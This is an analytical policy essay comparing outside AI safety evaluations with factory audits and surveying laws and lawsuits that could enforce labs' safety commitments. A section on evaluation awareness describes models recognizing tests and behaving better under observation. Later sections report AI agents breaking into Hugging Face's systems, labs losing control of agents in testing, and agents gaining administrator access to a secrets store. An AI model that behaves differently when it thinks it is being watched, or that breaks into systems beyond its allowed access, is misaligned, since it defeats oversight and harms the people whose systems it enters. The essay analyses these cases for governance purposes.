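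*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a critical opinion piece by someone who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. If OpenAI's account is right, they were an ordinary disciplinary matter. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something they shouldn't, but a company can also use a confidentiality rule to punish an employee for being too frank. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules applied.

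Either way, other employees have seen a contact for outside evaluators lose his job in a dispute that he says was about METR. Many will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may share and protecting anyone who follows them.

### How the terms compare with factory audits

The main safeguards that the factory research supports are mostly missing at both labs:

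| Safeguard | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the evaluator | Missing | Missing |
| The lab doesn't pay the evaluator | Present | Present for Transluce |
| Evaluators change regularly | Missing | Missing |
| The lab can't easily prepare | Partly present | Weaker, because the scope is agreed in advance |
| A second team repeats the measurements | Missing | Missing |

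Each lab picked its own evaluators, as suppliers often pick their own auditors. The White House accord keeps this arrangement by telling each company to hire an outside auditor. METR, Apollo and Transluce are credible choices, but a future manager under more pressure could choose an evaluator who is easier to please.

Social auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid, so refusing the lab's money removes one problem. But an evaluator can depend on a lab in other ways. METR needs access to do its most valuable work, and only a few labs can offer it. Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among its criteria for evaluators, but operational independence is hard to achieve for a team that works in the lab's offices with the lab's equipment and tools.

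Evaluators may be less strict with a lab they have worked with before. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before it began working inside the company, and Apollo had done joint research with OpenAI. In the same audit data, teams recorded 4% fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, although familiarity can also help an evaluator know where to look.

Evaluators' social ties to AI labs may be stronger than auditors' ties to the companies in most factory audits. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually mean a wait before an assessor can take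 a job at the company they assessed.

So far, METR's reviews of Anthropic seem independent. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR criticized a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have rejected the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence.

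In both that review and the November one, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR's independence would face a harder test if it thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic had already set the launch date.

A team that stays for weeks is harder to fool than an auditor who comes for a day. OpenAI's assessors have less of this advantage because they agreed in advance which training run or tests to examine. This arrangement would make it easy for a lab to steer them toward work it already believes is free of problems, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

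METR in effect checks Anthropic's claims, as it did with its 1.97 calculation, but no second team repeats METR's work the way engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so one might not notice another's mistake. Apollo's and METR's work on misbehavior may overlap enough for a large disagreement between them to be informative.

### When a model suspects a test

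Just as a factory can tidy up for an announced audit, an AI model may behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The problem is in one respect worse with models, because a surprise visit prevents a factory from preparing, but a model can recognize a test from its content, such as an email that makes blackmail implausibly easy.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show how often the model was sure it was being tested, or how often the thought changed its behavior. It also covers only the institute's test, not how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use.

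Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always behaves well when it identifies a task as a likely test, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it identifies 96% of tests this way, evaluators who run 1,000 tests will see misbehavior about twice. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave about 50 times in 1,000 real tasks, 25 times as often as in the tests. The actual gap between testing and real use could be much smaller, or zero if identifying a likely test doesn't change the model's behavior, but evaluators can't tell from a good test result alone.

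A model that is too ready to think it's in a simulation can also behave worse, because it may do things it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real. When Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests, they had discounted signs that the systems were real.

Embedded evaluators can reduce the problem by studying records of what models did during real work. Apollo, for example, plans to assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which doesn't require a staged test. Evaluators can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, to see whether they suspected a test. This works only if the models write down what actually influences them. Without such access, an evaluator is much like an auditor who can visit a factory only by appointment.

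### Proposals for better audits

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry body for evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. If every evaluator did so, readers could at least compare the terms and see when a lab had given one group much less access than another.

Another proposal would standardize the tests themselves. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that labs agree on shared methods for public tests and give their private tests to third parties to run. The private questions would stay secret, but the results could be published. The paper compares this to Euro NCAP, which has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because they want good ratings.

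This would make it harder for a lab to choose the method that makes its model look best. But Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, warns that testing a model without the software around it may mislead, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reported. A crash test is also much easier to standardize than a test for deception, because a car can't detect the test and behave differently.

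Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI safety is ready for audits in the usual sense. An auditor compares conduct with a standard, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and labs' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore wants outside evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators' work. Cotra works for METR but was giving her own views.

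Her proposal is in some ways a substitute for backchecks. If evaluators publish their evidence, an evaluator who is too friendly to the lab risks embarrassment when another researcher examines it. But as METR's November report shows, the lab can redact the evidence that other researchers would most need.

**Pooled funding and assigned auditors** would deal more directly with capture. If AI labs adopted the Gujarat design, every lab would pay into a common fund. A body that the labs didn't control would assign qualified evaluators at random, pay them a fixed fee, and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's includes these features. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

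Labs would have three serious objections to assigned auditors. One is secrecy, because some of what an evaluator sees could help attackers or competitors. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to refuse a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules as the first, because a backcheck can keep an evaluator honest even if its results stay private.

Security is a stronger objection, because each new evaluator gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping the work on the lab's premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI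 do, reduces this risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on the lab.

The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which is very few for a company of that size. If only a handful of groups can do this work, assigning them to labs by lottery won't change much, because each group will soon return to a lab it knows. The groups also aren't interchangeable, since a biosecurity specialist can't easily take over a study of deceptive behavior.

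Backchecks need fewer experts than a full rotation because the second team repeats only a sample of the work. Government institutes such as the UK's would be well suited to run them, since they already test models and don't rely on the labs for money. They would still need access to the same models and records as the first team, and for now the labs mostly decide whether to give it.

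## Which AI safety commitments can be enforced?

California can now fine a frontier lab for breaking its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to do the same. But the lab can usually rewrite the framework first. The European Union has much stronger powers, but only since August 2026. Breaking the White House accord carries no legal penalty. Courts can heavily punish false claims to customers and investors, so a lab may risk more by exaggerating its safety than by lowering it.

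| Commitment | What a breach can lead to | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, under state law | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in two states | State attorney general |
| Duties under the EU's AI Act | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or removal of the model from the market | European Commission |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Legal action by the state | California's attorney general |
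| Public claims about safety | Court orders, fines or damages | States and investors, sometimes customers |
| White House accord and Seoul commitments | Bad publicity | Nobody in particular |

### Three state laws

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the security of model weights and the risks from models they use only internally.

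The company must also publish a safety report by the time it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Google and xAI published reports weeks after releasing models in 2025, which would now probably break the law. (Google might still argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count, because the law exempts access given mainly for evaluating a model.)

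According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a company that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation and can be fined up to $1 million. In the Walmart case, by contrast, the company was not liable to anyone for ignoring the code it had written.

Only the attorney general can sue a lab over its framework. A lab can't forbid employees who work on severe risks to report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. This protection doesn't clearly cover talking to an outside evaluator such as METR, which one of the researchers OpenAI fired says his dispute was about.

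New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee the labs. The office will assess the large developers and report every year, according to Government Technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's authority to write and enforce detailed rules as broad.

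Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no equivalent requirement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
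| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the financial regulator | Attorney general |

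Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because the labs will want to sell their models in all three states.

The fines are small. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest company with a framework to follow could pay the maximum California fine with less than a day's revenue. If obeying its framework meant delaying a popular model by a month, the fine alone would give it little reason to wait. Several violations would bring larger fines, and a public finding that a lab had broken the law might worry its customers. Still, these penalties will mostly deter breaches that are cheap to avoid, such as publishing a report late.

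There is little public sign of enforcement so far, and California's first official reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 2027. The biggest incident of SB 53's first year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after the governor vetoed his broader bill, called the omission a mistake.

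OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the following month it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also have preferred a clear reporting rule that covers its rivals to lawsuits aimed at OpenAI alone.

### Can a lab weaken its framework and still comply?

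Suppose a lab's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for six weeks. California law prohibits the lab from releasing a model after only two weeks of testing, unless it first changes the promise to something like "as long as practicable". The lab must publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

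In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It published the new policy and its reasons, which is roughly what the law requires. SB 53 would have been more useful if Anthropic had left the promise in its published policy but not followed it.

The laws therefore mainly prevent secret breaches. This has some value, because critics and customers can react when a lab announces that it is weakening its commitments. A lab also can't excuse an earlier breach by changing its framework afterward. But the laws set almost no minimum for how cautious a framework must be, and each lab still chooses its own thresholds.

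Laws that fine labs for breaking their own safety frameworks may encourage them to promise less. A lab that commits to six weeks of testing risks a fine if it does less, but one that commits only to "appropriate" testing faces little risk. Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments were too vague to check even before any of these laws applied, and company lawyers now have another reason to keep them vague.

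The same weakness could limit the Illinois audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor will check whether a company complies with its own standards. An AI lab could therefore pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors compared a factory's smoke with a legal limit that the factory could not change. AI labs will also hire their own auditors, so the Illinois requirement leaves the main cause of audit capture in place.

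A more favorable view is that these laws are meant to produce evidence for stricter ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, supports letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. Governments know too little about AI risks to specify those practices yet, and strict rules might soon be out of date. But the report also finds that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information on serious incidents. Until it has both, the state will be trusting companies' claims more than checking them. New York's regulator could help by using its rulemaking power to require more specific frameworks.

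### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act is a stronger version of the same idea. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 explains how companies can meet the duties.

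A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model is released. It also agrees, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

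AI companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that refuses to sign, like Meta, has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more requests for information. Most labs therefore had a practical reason to sign, which few brands had when they adopted a factory code.

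Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

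A lab would also find it harder to avoid its commitments by rewriting its framework. The code requires it to give the AI Office the new version, and the Commission can decide that the framework no longer satisfies the Act. The lab still proposes its own limits on acceptable risk, so enforcement depends largely on whether the Commission's staff know enough to challenge them.

By early December 2026, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers over AI labs for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. It may hesitate to withdraw a model that European companies rely on. The EU could also cut back these powers, as it did with its supply chain law before that law applied to anyone.

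### What happens if a lab breaks the White House accord

The White House has now set dates for the companies in its September 2026 accord to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and establish minimum standards, but it has announced no penalty for missing those dates. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism at the signing either.

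Duball points out that President Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC is the agency that usually acts when a company deceives its customers.

A state could still sue a company for deception if the company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place. But if the company hired no auditor and said so, it would face only embarrassment.

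The president plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The board could make the accord more credible by publishing which companies had missed their deadlines, as Cambodia's program once named factories and their violations.

The White House had also kept secret its separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. In September a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish it.

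### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026, under laws much older than SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to contain them, and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Kasky used the same kind of law against Nike, but as a private citizen he had no power to subpoena the company.

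*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the state's complaint. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, the agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

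According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI took these risks knowingly. Duball cites some outside support for this: a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI disregarded staff warnings about security months before the attack. OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab faces. Other labs' models have broken into outside systems, but that doesn't show that OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

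The state wants a court order, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $25,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the size of the fine.

California also has a binding agreement with OpenAI that includes security commitments. The state's attorney general cleared OpenAI's plan to restructure in 2025, after the company signed the agreement. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI presumably can't rewrite this agreement by itself, whereas it can rewrite its framework under SB 53.

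Private groups are also trying to enforce the law through the courts. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The nonprofit also relies on a state law, in effect since January 2026, that prevents developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", and the nonprofit may first have to show that it has the right to sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and not its own.

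Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June. Four of the lawsuit's ten claims allege deceptive or unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The case is mostly about how ChatGPT affects ordinary users, including children, so it could make OpenAI more careful with its products without enforcing any promise about catastrophic risk.

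### What Anthropic's filing adds

Until recently, a private investor who felt misled about a lab's safety usually had to rely on a contract or prove fraud. Under American securities law, people who bought shares issued in Anthropic's public offering in the fall of 2026 can sue more easily. They can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the company's filing for the offering without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

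The damages could be far larger than any state fine. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, so if its shares fell 10% below the offering price because a safety claim in the filing proved false, investors would lose about $8.1 billion. Anthropic would pay less if it could show that something else had caused part of the fall. But even a fraction of $8.1 billion would give its managers a strong reason to check what they say about safety.

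Securities law protects investors from false statements but does nothing directly for people harmed by a model. A lab can comply by accurately describing a serious danger and then continuing as before. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could have real-world consequences, as Duball reported in September. Such warnings inform investors but also make it harder for them to argue later that they weren't told about the risks.

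The critics who called Anthropic unsafe in November would not necessarily have a case, because Anthropic had announced its policy changes. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, because reasonable investors don't rely on such statements. An investor would have a better chance if Anthropic had said it ran a particular test on every model and internal records showed it had skipped the test on some.

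### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to a December 2026 report by Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would give the government these powers over dangerous models but would not itself set binding safety standards for labs to follow.
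- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problems with voluntary commitments, because labs would not choose their evaluators and the cost of an accident would no longer depend on what they had promised. But the bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. President Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. In some countries, a labor code lasted decades without a law to back it, so the labs can't be sure that a law is coming.

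### Are the forces that made factory codes binding present?

Factory codes became enforceable through some combination of a disaster, an organized counterparty that could sign and enforce an agreement, a threat to market access, and a regulator.

AI has had alarming incidents but no known equivalent of Rana Plaza. The Hugging Face attack led to lawsuits, a White House accord and OpenAI's change of position on SB 53. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But the companies jointly responded with a pact that has no penalties. The AI attacks so far may be too mild to produce a binding agreement, since even the 112 deaths at Tazreen in Bangladesh did not persuade enough brands to sign one.

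Labs face a real threat of losing market access only in Europe, where the Commission can take a model off the market. American states can fine labs under their new laws, but those laws give them no general power to stop a lab from selling a dangerous model. All three proposals in Congress would create that power nationally.

The EU has an AI Office and New York is setting one up, while California and Illinois rely on attorneys general who have many other laws to enforce. Germany's experience with BAFA, the agency that enforces its supply chain law, suggests tracking how many staff these offices get and what they work on, because a company can ignore a strict law if nobody has time to investigate.

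The labs have no organized counterparty like the unions that took two brands to arbitration in The Hague. Investors can sue, but mainly to recover their own losses, and nonprofits may lack standing to sue. The closest substitute for the unions is a state attorney general. OpenAI accepted binding security commitments in 2025 when it wanted California to clear its restructuring, which suggests that governments can get more than a voluntary pledge when a lab needs something from them.
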